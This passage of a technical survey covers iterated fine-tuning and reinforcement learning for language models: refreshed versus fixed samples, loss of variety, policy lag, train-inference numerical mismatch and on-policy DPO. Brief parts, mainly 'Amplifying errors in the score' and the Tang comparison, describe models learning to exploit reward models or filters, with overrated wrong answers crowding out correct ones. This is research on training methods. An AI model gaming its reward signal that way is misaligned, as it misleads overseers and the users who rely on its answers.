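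The single step is imprecise because 24 samples from the original model contain only 1.2 successes on average, and those one or two responses must receive 77% of the weight. In the third round, nearly half of the samples are successes before any reweighting.

### Does refreshing find rare successes sooner?

Shu and colleagues also prove that exact refreshing raises the chance of at least one success for a given number of samples. In the example, drawing all 24 samples from the original model gives a 71% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁴). With three exact rounds of eight, the success rate is 5% in the first batch, 17% in the second and 46% in the third, so the chance of at least one success is 99.9%.

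The theorem assumes exact updates, which real training can't deliver. An exact first round raises the success rate to 17% whatever the eight samples contain, but all eight fail 66% of the time. When they do, a developer who keeps only successful samples has nothing to train on, so the model doesn't change. BOLT gives the eight failures equal weights and trains on them, which can only make those failures more likely.

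With rewards of 0 and 1 and a single isolated prompt, the model can't improve before its first success, so the chance of at least one success in 24 filtered samples stays at 71% with or without drawing new samples after each round.

Shu and colleagues correct for inexact rounds by subtracting the distance between the real and exact policies from each round's success rate. If the first batch contains no success, that distance is at least 12 percentage points in the second round. The corrected success rate is then no higher than the original 5%, so the correction removes the whole advantage in the case where the developer needs it.

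Graded rewards can restore some of it. Suppose a solution needs two steps and the model gets each right 22% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 5% of the time. If the scorer gives partial credit for the first step, a batch of eight samples has an 87% chance of containing at least one to reinforce. Raising the first step's success rate to 50% raises the whole problem's to 11%, even if the model has not yet solved it.

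Improvement on one prompt can also carry over to others, which the theorem leaves out because it treats each prompt separately. Zelikman and colleagues saw this with addition. At the start, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. Without hints, accuracy on sums of a given length stayed low until the model had learned sums one digit shorter. Later rounds could then collect correct solutions to long sums that the first round would almost never have produced. With hints, the model learned several lengths at once, and overall accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. After Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, though it had never trained on sums of those lengths.

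### Experiments with fixed and refreshed samples

BOLT compares training on one fixed set of reference samples with training on samples redrawn from the improved model. The table gives each run's best accuracy at any saved checkpoint and its accuracy at the last checkpoint both runs reached.

| Benchmark and model | Before training | Fixed, best | Refreshed, best | Fixed, last | Refreshed, last |
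|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 48.29 | 54.44 | 55.46 | 51.78 | 54.84 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 87.72 | 90.67 | 91.69 | 90.67 | 91.69 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B | 92.03 | 95.12 | 96.39 | 92.04 | 94.37 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.39 | 92.39 | 94.13 | 91.96 | 94.13 |

Refreshing the samples raised the best score by 1.0 to 1.7 points in all four comparisons. These are small differences between single runs. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so one point there is about 13 problems. Shu and colleagues also caution that they did not match the budgets, so the refreshed runs may have gained from extra sampling as well as from better samples.

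The difference is larger at the last checkpoint in three of the four comparisons. When the 9-billion-parameter model was trained on the fixed set for too long, its GSM8K score fell from 95.12% to 92.04%, almost exactly where it began. The refreshed run also declined but kept about half of its gain. Refreshing the samples seems to slow this decline without preventing it, since two of the four refreshed runs peaked and then fell.

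Singh and colleagues came closer to comparing equal numbers of samples. On MATH, they drew three times the usual number of solutions from the original PaLM 2-L and trained on them in a single round, which gave a score of 40.3%. With the usual number per round, the model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. Three rounds use as many samples as the large single round, and two rounds use fewer, so the number of samples can't explain the higher accuracy. However, the margin after three rounds is only 1.6 points. In a separate test, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000, which Singh and colleagues attributed to chance variation between runs that they lacked the resources to repeat.

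The effect is much larger in work on shortening a model's reasoning. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample eight solutions per problem from the current model, take one SFT step on those that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and sample again. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, this cut the average length across five mathematics benchmarks from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%.

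To test whether fresh samples were responsible, Zhao and colleagues built a comparison version with the same filter. They collected enough problems for 50 steps at a time, trained on the resulting dataset for one pass, and repeated this seven times. On MATH-500, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with fresh samples quickly began giving short answers and kept its accuracy. The comparison model shortened its answers only a little and lost substantial accuracy. They conclude that on-policy data is the main reason their method works.

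The comparison version renews its samples seven times, so it is less fixed than that conclusion suggests. The experiment measures how much it hurts to wait about 50 steps between refreshes, and training on a set drawn only once might do worse. The loss of accuracy is also surprising, since both versions train only on correct solutions. Stale samples can explain slow progress more easily than new mistakes. With only one model and one benchmark, it is hard to rule out that another difference between the training procedures contributed.

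### Fixed data can become too easy

The methods above renew a model's own responses. *PolicyLong* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the documents used to train models to handle longer texts. Suitable documents are scarce, so an earlier method, EntropyLong, builds them. It finds places in a document where the model's next-word predictions are very uncertain, searches for other documents that reduce the uncertainty, and puts them in front of the original. The model can then predict the difficult words only by using information from far back in the text.

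EntropyLong selects all its data once, with the untrained model. PolicyLong divides training into four stages and repeats the selection with the current model at each stage. Jia and colleagues found that the original selection became outdated during training. At positions that were hard for the untrained model, the median entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, fell from 6.63 to 5.34. The documents were still as valid as before, but the model had less left to learn from them.

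Because the objective here is to predict text, training on an old selection of samples does not bias it. Drawing new samples after each round helps only by focusing a limited amount of training on text the model does not yet predict well.

Drawing new samples after each round had only a small benefit by itself in tests by Jia and colleagues. They averaged scores at lengths of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and reasoning over long texts.

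| Data selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| EntropyLong, selected once | 66.66 |
| Selection refreshed at each stage | 67.14 |
| Selected once, with distracting documents added | 67.46 |
| Selected once, with distracting documents and a rising difficulty threshold | 67.91 |
| All three | 68.53 |

Refreshing alone added 0.48 points, and adding it to the other two changes gave a further 0.62. In another pair of runs, which differed only in whether the distracting documents came from a refreshed search, refreshing added 0.45 points to an average that included shorter texts. Most of PolicyLong's advantage over EntropyLong therefore comes from the distracting documents and the rising threshold. The full advantage is reliable, since it averaged 1.67 points across three pairs of training runs on the average that included shorter texts, and no method's scores varied by more than about 0.3 points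 from run to run.

Jia and colleagues also varied the number of stages while keeping the total amount of training text the same. The average score was 76.11 with two stages, 76.55 with three, 76.67 with four and 76.45 with five. They suggest that with five stages, each stage has too little data to be useful. The single-stage run, which scored 74.93, was plain EntropyLong, so the gain from one stage to two includes the effect of the distracting documents.

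### Overfitting to a fixed set of prompts

Each round draws new responses to the same training problems. In the ReST-EM experiments, accuracy on those problems rose steadily with every round, but accuracy on test problems rose mainly in the first. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had 2,342 training problems and MATH had 7,500. The HumanEval comparison suggests that restarting from the original model limits how much general ability the model loses in each round, but it still trains on the same problems.

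### Losing variety

The formula for π_K implies that exact rounds preserve the ratio of probabilities between any two responses with the same reward, so they do not favour one correct solution over another. When each round uses a finite number of samples, chance alone reduces the variety of correct solutions.

Suppose a model is equally likely to use either of two correct methods for a problem, and in each round it fits ten kept solutions exactly. One round may by chance contain six solutions by the first method and four by the second, so the next round starts with probabilities of 60% and 40%. On average, the probability that two new solutions use different methods shrinks by a tenth per round, falling to 73% of its original value after three rounds and 19% after 16. If a batch contains no solutions by one of the methods, the model never produces that method again. A neural network loses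 variety more slowly because it learns from many problems together and does not fit each one exactly.

Sampling settings can speed up the loss of variety. Many developers sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.6, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% are sampled 66% and 34% of the time. If the model learns to match those samples and the developer samples at 0.6 again, the likelier token reaches 76% in the second round and 87% in the third, even without any reward. In the experiments on shorter reasoning, temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6 made answers far too short and lowered accuracy, which collapsed in some cases. Temperatures of 1.2 and 1.5 made training unstable. Zhao and colleagues recommend exactly 1.0, because at any other temperature the samples don't come from the policy that the method trains.

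Measured losses of variety are less severe than these calculations might suggest. ReST-EM increased PaLM 2-L's chance of solving a MATH problem at least once in k attempts for every k that Singh and colleagues tried, although the gain was usually largest for a single attempt. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 but ran only a few rounds. On-policy SFT hardly changed the share of problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved at least once, which was 73.5% before training and 73.6% after. These measures would not detect that a model had stopped using one of two correct methods, because it could still solve the problem with the other.

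Repetition may also make a model's confidence less trustworthy. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR-style training often damages calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

### Amplifying errors in the score

Repeating the tilt increases the weight of every response the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. In the 5% example, suppose the reward model gives correct responses a score of 1 and wrong ones 0, except for a rare kind of wrong response that sounds unusually confident, which gets 1.5. The language model produces this kind 0.25% of the time. Each exact round multiplies the weight of correct responses by 4 and the weight of these overrated ones by 8.

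| Rounds | Correct | Overrated | Other wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.25% | 95% |
| 1 | 17% | 2% | 81% |
| 3 | 59% | 24% | 17% |
| 5 | 38% | 61% | 1% |

After three rounds the model is much better, but after five the overrated responses outnumber the correct ones. The average score rises throughout. Shu and colleagues show that if no score is wrong by more than ε, the errors change the log probability of any response under the target by at most 2ε/β in a single round. Since K rounds act like one round at β/K, the bound grows to 2Kε/β.

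Checking only the final answer can similarly let faulty reasoning through. On CommonsenseQA's five-option questions, a random guess passes the filter 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at higher temperatures let through more solutions that were right by luck. When they trained on such solutions in the arithmetic task, the model's written working gradually became nonsensical and the model stopped improving. But with their standard settings, the reasoning seems to have improved. Crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's explanations above the original model's on questions that both had answered correctly.

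Biases in the training loss can build up in the same way. Zhao and colleagues at first divided each response's loss by the response's length, which gave tokens in short responses larger updates. Each update made short responses more common in the next batch, and after about 250 steps both length and accuracy had fallen almost to zero. Dividing by the length of the longest response in the batch instead kept training stable.

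If the model being trained also scores the samples, its scoring errors can add to the errors in its later outputs. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) includes two rounds of Self-Rewarding, which works this way, as a baseline. For a model based on Mistral-7B, the second round lowered the MATH score from 25.70 to 23.90, though the average over three benchmarks rose from 24.40 to 25.22. For another model, SciGLM-6B, both figures rose. The experiment does not show whether scoring errors caused the drop in the Mistral-based model's MATH score.

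Long rounds give developers a chance to catch responses that exploit flaws in the reward model, because they can inspect the filtered dataset before the model trains on it. *RAFT* recommends monitoring the dataset for such responses.

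## How old may samples be before training suffers?

A developer can use one round of samples for a single update or for a whole training run, so on-policy and fixed samples are two ends of one scale. A sample's position on that scale is its policy lag, the number of updates between the version of the model that produced it and the version being trained on it. If the developer copies the latest weights to the generating software every s updates, the lag climbs from 0 to s − 1 and then drops back to 0. In on-policy training, s = 1. With fixed samples from the starting model, the developer never copies the weights again, so s is infinite.

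### Why developers accept lag

In the simplest synchronous design, the system generates a batch of responses, trains on it, copies the new weights to the generator and starts again. The engineering blog post *Asynchronous RL for Reasoning Models* points out that each step then takes as long as the longest response in the batch. If most responses take 40 seconds and one takes 320, much of the hardware sits idle for more than four minutes. Moving generation to separate machines does not remove the wait by itself. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* describes one such arrangement in which training still cannot start until every response has come back, and both generation and training stop while the weights transfer.

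The waits are worse for agents, which use tools in the middle of a response. Google's *Scaling Agentic RL* notes that expensive chips sit idle while an agent runs code or waits for a web search. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) adds that some agent tasks finish in minutes while others take hours or days.

An asynchronous system avoids the wait by generating on one set of machines while training on another, but its samples lag behind the model being trained. A response that takes as long to generate as 20 updates take to compute is 20 updates old when it is finished. Developers can cap this lag, and *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026) allows at most two updates.

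PipelineRL, a third design, sends new weights to the generating machines in the middle of a response. In the 20-update example, the first token is still 20 updates old when the response is finished, but the last token is current and the average lag is about 10. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) used PipelineRL to train a 15-billion-parameter reasoning model, with half of their 64 processors generating responses and half training. They call this "asynchronous on-policy training", though strictly it is only close to on-policy.

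When a response spans several versions of the model, it is not obvious which probability belongs in the denominator of its importance weight. *[WIP] Justifying Importance Sampling with Sliding Latest Policy Trajectories* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) defines a separate sampling policy for each response, which uses whichever version was active at each token. If the system records each token's probability when sampling it, the denominator is the product of the recorded probabilities.

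Asynchrony can also change the mix of prompts the samples come from, because quick tasks finish first. Pardinas and colleagues wanted 10% of their responses to come from function-calling tasks and 15% from logic puzzles, but in the first batch of logs the shares were 20.5% and 5.7%. They corrected this by drawing more prompts from whichever kind of task was below its target. By update 250, the shares were within 0.03 percentage points of their targets on average. Importance weights on the responses would not have fixed this, because they correct for the probability of a response given its prompt, not for the mix of prompts.

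### Experiments on the refresh interval

*GAC* (2026) traces asynchronous training to A3C and IMPALA, two systems for general reinforcement learning. IMPALA used importance weights to correct for lag. Noukhovitch and colleagues brought asynchronous training to RLHF in 2024 and asked how much lag it could tolerate. Of the methods they tried, online DPO was the most robust to old samples.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they refreshed the model that generates the training responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answer, and separately on real users' requests, where a reward model scored the responses. Offline runs used responses from the starting model throughout. "Semi-online" runs refreshed the generating model every 5, 10 or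 100 updates, and online runs refreshed it after every update. They also ran GRPO, but only on-policy. MATH-500 and NuminaMath measure accuracy on mathematics. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use another language model to judge answers to general requests.

| Method | Refresh interval | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
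| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing the samples every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update, and both were clearly better than never refreshing. On general requests, refreshing every 10 updates did well on AlpacaEval but scored 7 points below online DPO on Arena-Hard, where the 95% margins are only about 2 points. Refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable to use. That run had only 1,000 prompts, and 32 updates covered them all, so an interval of 100 would have meant about three passes over the prompts with responses from the same old model.

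DPO may tolerate lag unusually well. As Lanchantin and colleagues point out, its loss, unlike the policy gradient, does not depend on how the responses were generated. In some runs, they also updated the reference policy whenever they updated the generating model, so a longer interval between updates made both the reference and the samples older, and the two effects are hard to separate. The reference does affect results. When they left it fixed in online DPO on mathematics, responses became very short and the reward on held-out problems fell.

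Measuring entropy on old samples can fail to reveal that the model has lost it. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the entropy of the model's next-token predictions during the mathematics runs, and it fell sharply in every run except the offline one. But they calculated entropy on the training responses, which in the offline run came from the starting model. They acknowledge that the offline model may have lost entropy too without the measurement detecting it.

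### Different probabilities from the same weights

Even a system with no lag may not be on-policy. Most developers generate samples with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and train with different software, such as FSDP. In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues showed that the two can assign significantly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical model weights. For some tokens, one gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. To correct for this, they proposed truncated importance weights. Their workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that these kept training stable even when the generating model used low-precision numbers.

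The difference comes from rounding. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a four-bit number format that has no value between 2 and 3. In that format (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2, because 2.5 rounds down to 2. Larger formats have the same problem on a smaller scale. A model's output depends on very long sums. The generating software handles one new token at a time and the training software handles a whole response at once, so they add up the terms in different orders. Many developers widen the gap further by quantising the generating model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to make it faster.

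NVIDIA's *Run High-Throughput Reinforcement Learning Training with End-to-End FP8 Precision* measures the gap as the average of

exp(|log π_train(y_t) − log π_gen(y_t)|)

over all tokens, where the two probabilities come from the training and generating software. Perfect agreement gives 1, and NVIDIA treats values below about 1.03 to 1.05 as acceptable. That is small for a single token. But by the calculation used earlier for a 2% shift, a 3% shift at each of 5,000 tokens leaves only about 1% of the samples usable if the developer weights whole responses. Using eight-bit numbers in both training and generation gave a smaller gap than using them in generation alone, even though training then became less precise.

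### How a small mismatch can grow

SFT works well on text from a completely different model, so it is strange that reinforcement learning should fail over rounding errors. Marek and Ryabinin's explanation begins with the average update at one position in a response. Let q be the generating software's distribution over the next token, let π_θ be the training software's, and let R be the reward or advantage. Then

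E_q[R ∇log π_θ] = E_q[R] · E_q[∇log π_θ] + Cov_q(R, ∇log π_θ).

The covariance shows which tokens led to higher rewards. The other term, which Marek and Ryabinin call drift, is zero on-policy because the average of ∇log π_θ under π_θ is zero. Off-policy, E_q[∇log π_θ] is the direction SFT would take on samples from q, the generating software's distribution, so a positive average reward pulls the model towards q whether or not that improves the model.

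The 17 × 3 example shows why this can be worse than learning from a fixed source. Suppose both answers earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn, and rounding always lowers the parameter s by 0.1 in the generating software. When the training software gives "51" a probability of 0.5, the generating software gives it 0.475. If the generating model stayed fixed, training would lower the probability to 0.475 and stop. But the system copies the new weights to the generating software after each update, and rounding lowers s by another 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, the probability of "51" falls to about 0.14 after 100 updates and keeps falling.

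Subtracting the average reward removes the drift in this example because each response is a single token. In longer responses, drift remains because the expected advantage depends on how the response begins. After a promising beginning, the expected advantage is positive, so training pulls the model towards the generating software. After a beginning with a mistake, it is negative, so training pushes the model away.

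Score centering removes the drift directly. It replaces ∇log π_θ(y_t) with

∇log π_θ(y_t) − E_q[∇log π_θ],

which averages zero under q by construction. In the example, the average update is then zero and the probability of "51" stays at 0.5 apart from sampling noise. The method needs the generating software's probabilities for every possible next token, which would take up about 20 terabytes for a batch of 1,024 long responses. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens and fill in the rest from the training software's distribution. Their runs took within 1% of the usual time.

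They tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model with increasingly coarse quantisation of the generating software. With mild quantisation, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. With coarser quantisation, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 updates, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance weights reached 51%. At the coarsest setting, score centering reached 30%, truncated weights 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

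These experiments make a good case that drift causes the collapse under severe mismatch, since correcting only the drift prevents the collapse. The case is weaker for ordinary mismatch, because Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch severe on purpose and used short responses, assuming that a mild mismatch does the same damage over a longer run. They report struggling to find natural settings bad enough to show differences between the best methods within a few hours of computing.

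Score centering alone does not fully correct for lag. When the generating model was refreshed only every 64 updates, score centering did worse alone than in combination with truncated or masked importance weights (masking drops tokens whose weights are extreme). Score centering removes the drift, but the remaining covariance is still averaged over the old model's tokens. This matters little while the old and current models have nearly the same distribution, but more once the current model has moved far from the old one. The KL-penalised method from Bai and colleagues, described earlier, builds on score centering.

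### Telling lag from numerical mismatch

Comparing the generating software's recorded probability with the training software's current one mixes the two sources of error. Li and colleagues, in the number-puzzle experiments described earlier, separate them with a third probability, which the training software calculates using the older weights that generated the sample. If θ_old stands for those weights,

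log(π_θ/q) = log(π_θ/π_θ_old) + log(π_θ_old/q).

The first term on the right is the effect of lag, since only the weights differ, and the second is the numerical mismatch, since only the software differs. Suppose the generating software recorded a probability of 0.50 for a token. The training software gives the token 0.51 with the same weights and 0.60 after several updates. The total log error is 0.18, of which 0.16 comes from lag and 0.02 from numerical mismatch.

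Li and colleagues found that the numerical part stayed about the same size throughout training, while the lag part grew as the model changed. Their earlier comparison on Qwen3-0.6B tested a stale generating model, which kept its initial weights for all 40 updates, a quantised one, which used eight-bit numbers but current weights, and one that was both stale and quantised.

| Correction | Quantised | Stale | Both |
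|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Truncated weights with centering | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

On-policy training reached 46.5%, so score centering alone was enough to correct for quantisation but far from enough to correct for staleness. The accuracies come from only 64 test problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. For example, adding quantisation to a stale model probably doesn't really help truncated weights.

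The split also explains a disagreement about PPO. In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments PPO still worked with stale samples, but in Li and colleagues' it collapsed to 0%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to which policy each group used as the denominator of PPO's clipped ratio. Their runs used the training model as it stood just before each batch. With that denominator, the ratio always starts at 1, however old the samples are, so clipping can't limit the effect of staleness.

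Clipping may sometimes cause the damage itself. In a synchronous run with one update per batch, every importance weight should be exactly 1. If the trainer and generator compute different probabilities for the same tokens, some weights fall outside the clipping band before the model has changed, and those tokens drop out of training. The blog post *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl* attributes failures with mixed precision to this interaction between mismatch and clipping. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a case from the company Fireworks in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens in a run with the GLM-5.2 model, and the reward collapsed around update 20. A run with exactly matched arithmetic discarded no tokens and stayed stable.

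Matching the arithmetic removes both the drift and the unwanted clipping, so the GLM-5.2 comparison cannot show which caused the collapse. Marek and Ryabinin's plain policy gradient collapsed without clipping, so clipping cannot be the only cause. *GAC* focuses on lag instead and attributes instability to successive updates that point in nearly the same direction. This is compatible with drift, because a persistent bias would push the model the same way at each update.

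A developer can find out which problem a run has by testing each source alone. Running synchronously with the ordinary software removes lag and leaves numerical mismatch, while running asynchronously with matched arithmetic removes the mismatch and leaves the lag. The three-probability split gives the same information within a single run, but it requires keeping the older weights or calculating their probabilities before discarding them. A single KL divergence between the generating and training models cannot separate the two sources. Li and colleagues also found that a KL divergence measured on the old model's text failed to detect some collapses, presumably because the new model had started to write text that the old one rarely wrote.

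### Matching the arithmetic exactly

Numerical mismatch, unlike lag, can be eliminated through engineering. In November 2025, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrated a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which generation and training gave probabilities that were identical to the last bit. Such matching used to cause a large slowdown. By October 2026, vLLM had achieved it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash while keeping 91% of the usual generation speed.

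In *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) eliminated the mismatch between generation and training on 64 of Google's chips. They fixed the order of additions within each chip and between chips, used one procedure to turn the model's outputs into probabilities, and had training reuse the generating software's calculation. To find remaining differences, they compare three probabilities for each token: the one computed when the model first generated it, the one the generating software computes when it scores the finished response, and the one computed in training. The first two differ if the generating software gives inconsistent results, and the last two differ if the generating and training programs calculate the probability differently.

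Once the numerical mismatch is removed, lag is the only mismatch left. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* that importance weights can handle lag without clipping. Their evidence comes from REINFORCE Zero, a method that multiplies each token's policy gradient by its unclipped importance weight. Training stayed stable for 20,000 updates. The method also learned with a lag of 64 on tool-use tasks and with lags of 2 and 8 on mathematics. It completed training steps 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training with the same matched arithmetic.

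The 2.40 figure measures how many updates the system completes, not how soon the model reaches a given accuracy. If lag makes each update less useful, the speedup in reaching that accuracy is smaller. The baseline also used matched arithmetic, which slows generation somewhat, so the advantage over the fastest synchronous software may be smaller too.

REINFORCE Zero contradicts an earlier finding. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, worked on single-response reasoning but deteriorated in large-scale asynchronous training of agents, and it uses truncated weights instead. Mismatched arithmetic could explain the difference, since the *Let It Flow* system also used separate programs for generation and training, but nobody has rerun it with matched arithmetic.

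The two accounts of numerical mismatch also differ somewhat. Shen and colleagues describe it as fluctuating, while Li and colleagues found it nearly constant. This matters because a random error would mostly average out over many updates, while a constant one accumulates, as in the 17 × 3 example. Both could be right about different systems, because quantisation rounds the same weights in much the same way each time, whereas differences in the order of addition may be closer to random.

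### Why the number of updates is a poor measure of age

A lag of 64 may be harmless in one experiment and badly damage training in another. Li and colleagues trained a small model with a high learning rate. Their stale model was never more than 40 updates behind, yet even with the best correction, accuracy was about 14 points lower than with on-policy training. In other experiments, REINFORCE Zero still worked with a lag of 64, and DPO with a refresh interval of 100.

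How far the model moves depends on the size of the updates as well as their number. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Song and others that collapse in asynchronous GRPO depends on the lag multiplied by the learning rate. By that rule, a lag of 64 updates at a tenth of the learning rate is about as risky as a lag of six at the full rate. Response length also matters, so a lag limit that works for short mathematics answers may fail for an agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens.

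Li and colleagues propose refreshing the generating model according to how far the policy has moved. Their method, discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), uses score centering for the numerical part of the error and clips the lag part relative to the older weights. It also calculates the effective sample size from the lag part of the importance weights and copies the latest model weights to the generating model when this size falls below half the number of samples. On Qwen3-1.7B, these refreshes prevented collapses that clipping alone did not. On Qwen3-0.6B, DLC was no more accurate than truncated importance weights with centering (31.7% versus 32.0%).

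## Does preference training need comparisons of the model's own responses?

Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO still worked well with fairly old samples but did clearly worse when the samples were never replaced. The form of DPO's loss helps explain both findings.

### How the DPO loss uses response pairs

DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. In this model, if two responses to a prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A reward gap of 1 gives a probability of 73%.

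DPO writes each reward in terms of the policy, using the rearranged closed form for π_opt given earlier. The β log Z(x) terms cancel when two responses answer the same prompt, which leaves the margin

m_θ = β log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. DPO minimises

L_DPO(θ) = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l)∼D}[log σ(m_θ)].

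The source of the responses affects the DPO loss only through D, the distribution of labelled pairs. If both responses are sampled from a distribution q, then q determines how often each pair occurs, and therefore how much it counts, but not which margin is correct for it. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, DPO reaches π_opt for any q that can produce every response. SFT doesn't have this property, because its target is proportional to q.

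Each training step follows the average of

β (1 − σ(m_θ)) (∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)).

The training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it is smaller for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

Real datasets leave out most possible responses. Suppose a model can answer A, B or C, the dataset compares only A with B, and people prefer A 73% of the time. If β = 1 and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is smallest when A is about 2.7 times as likely as B. As long as that ratio stays the same, the loss is the same whatever probability the model gives C.

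| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| Trained, C unchanged | 66% | 24% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Trained, C now common | 7% | 3% | 90% | 1.77 |

Both trained policies have the lowest possible loss and rank A above B with exactly the right confidence. But one of them answers C nine times out of ten, and nobody has judged C.

The KL penalty was meant to prevent this kind of drift, but DPO applies it only through the responses in the dataset. RLHF calculates the penalty on the policy's own responses, so it would reflect the move to C. Comparing the policy's own responses would also expose the problem. If the third policy in the table generated the pairs, about 18% of them would compare C with A or B, and the labels would show whether the increase in C's probability was justified.

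### When on-policy sampling helped

Two studies in 2024 started much of the debate over how much this matters in practice. Both compared offline training with methods that fit a reward model to the same comparisons, then use it to score newly sampled responses. Sampling added no new human judgments, so any benefit from it is somewhat surprising.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, began with an artificial problem in which responses had ten tokens and the reward was known exactly. They then trained language models to write responses of a given length, using a reward model learned from comparisons. Finally, they used two sets of general requests, with a separate reward model in place of human judges.

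The experiments varied how on-policy the training was by changing the number of responses collected before each round of updates. In the length experiments with PPO, each update used 64 responses. Collecting 64 at a time kept every update on-policy, while collecting 256 meant that the last of the four updates used responses generated by the model as it was three updates earlier.

| Goal in the length experiments | Best responses under the reference policy | Effect of fresher samples | Offline DPO compared with SFT on preferred responses |
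|---|---|---|---|
| As short as possible | Rare | Faster and better training | Much better |
| As short as possible, with mostly shortened responses in the comparison data | Rare | Larger gains | Much better |
| Close to the average length | Common | Little difference | About the same |

On-policy sampling helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy, because the model then had to change a lot. The same pattern appeared in the artificial problem. On general requests, a 1.4-billion-parameter model also got higher reward when trained on more recently generated samples, with both the plain policy gradient and reward-weighted SFT.

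The last column of the table concerns a separate benefit, lowering the probability of rejected responses. Tajwar and colleagues call this a negative gradient. DPO has one, while SFT on preferred responses only raises probabilities. In the artificial problem, they added a negative gradient to best-of-n training, and this nearly closed its gap with IPO, a close relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin. On real preference data, SFT on the preferred responses raised the probability of the rejected ones too, presumably because the two were similar.

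The benefits of sampling from the current model and of comparing responses add up. Tajwar and colleagues tested an on-policy version of DPO, in which they sampled several responses from the current model, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the resulting pairs. In both tasks that rewarded short responses, this method beat offline DPO, PPO and reward-weighted SFT on fresh samples. When the best length was close to the average, all the methods did about equally well.

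PPO learned about as well when it reused each sample for eight updates as when it used each sample for one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to clipping. Best-of-n training, which has no clipping, worked better with two updates per sample than with one, but many more made it worse because each extra pass pulls the model back towards the older policy that generated the samples.

### Writing good responses and ranking them

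Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Without this control, a method can look better simply because it moved the model further. They trained 770-million-parameter models with IPO on four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side chatbot comparisons from Chat Arena. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges.

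Online and offline training both improved the model at first, then made it worse as it learned to exploit its training signal. But models trained online generally won more comparisons at a given KL divergence, and their best result was higher on all four datasets, with the largest gaps for summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, which if anything favoured offline training. However, they did not equalise computing time, and online training needs more.

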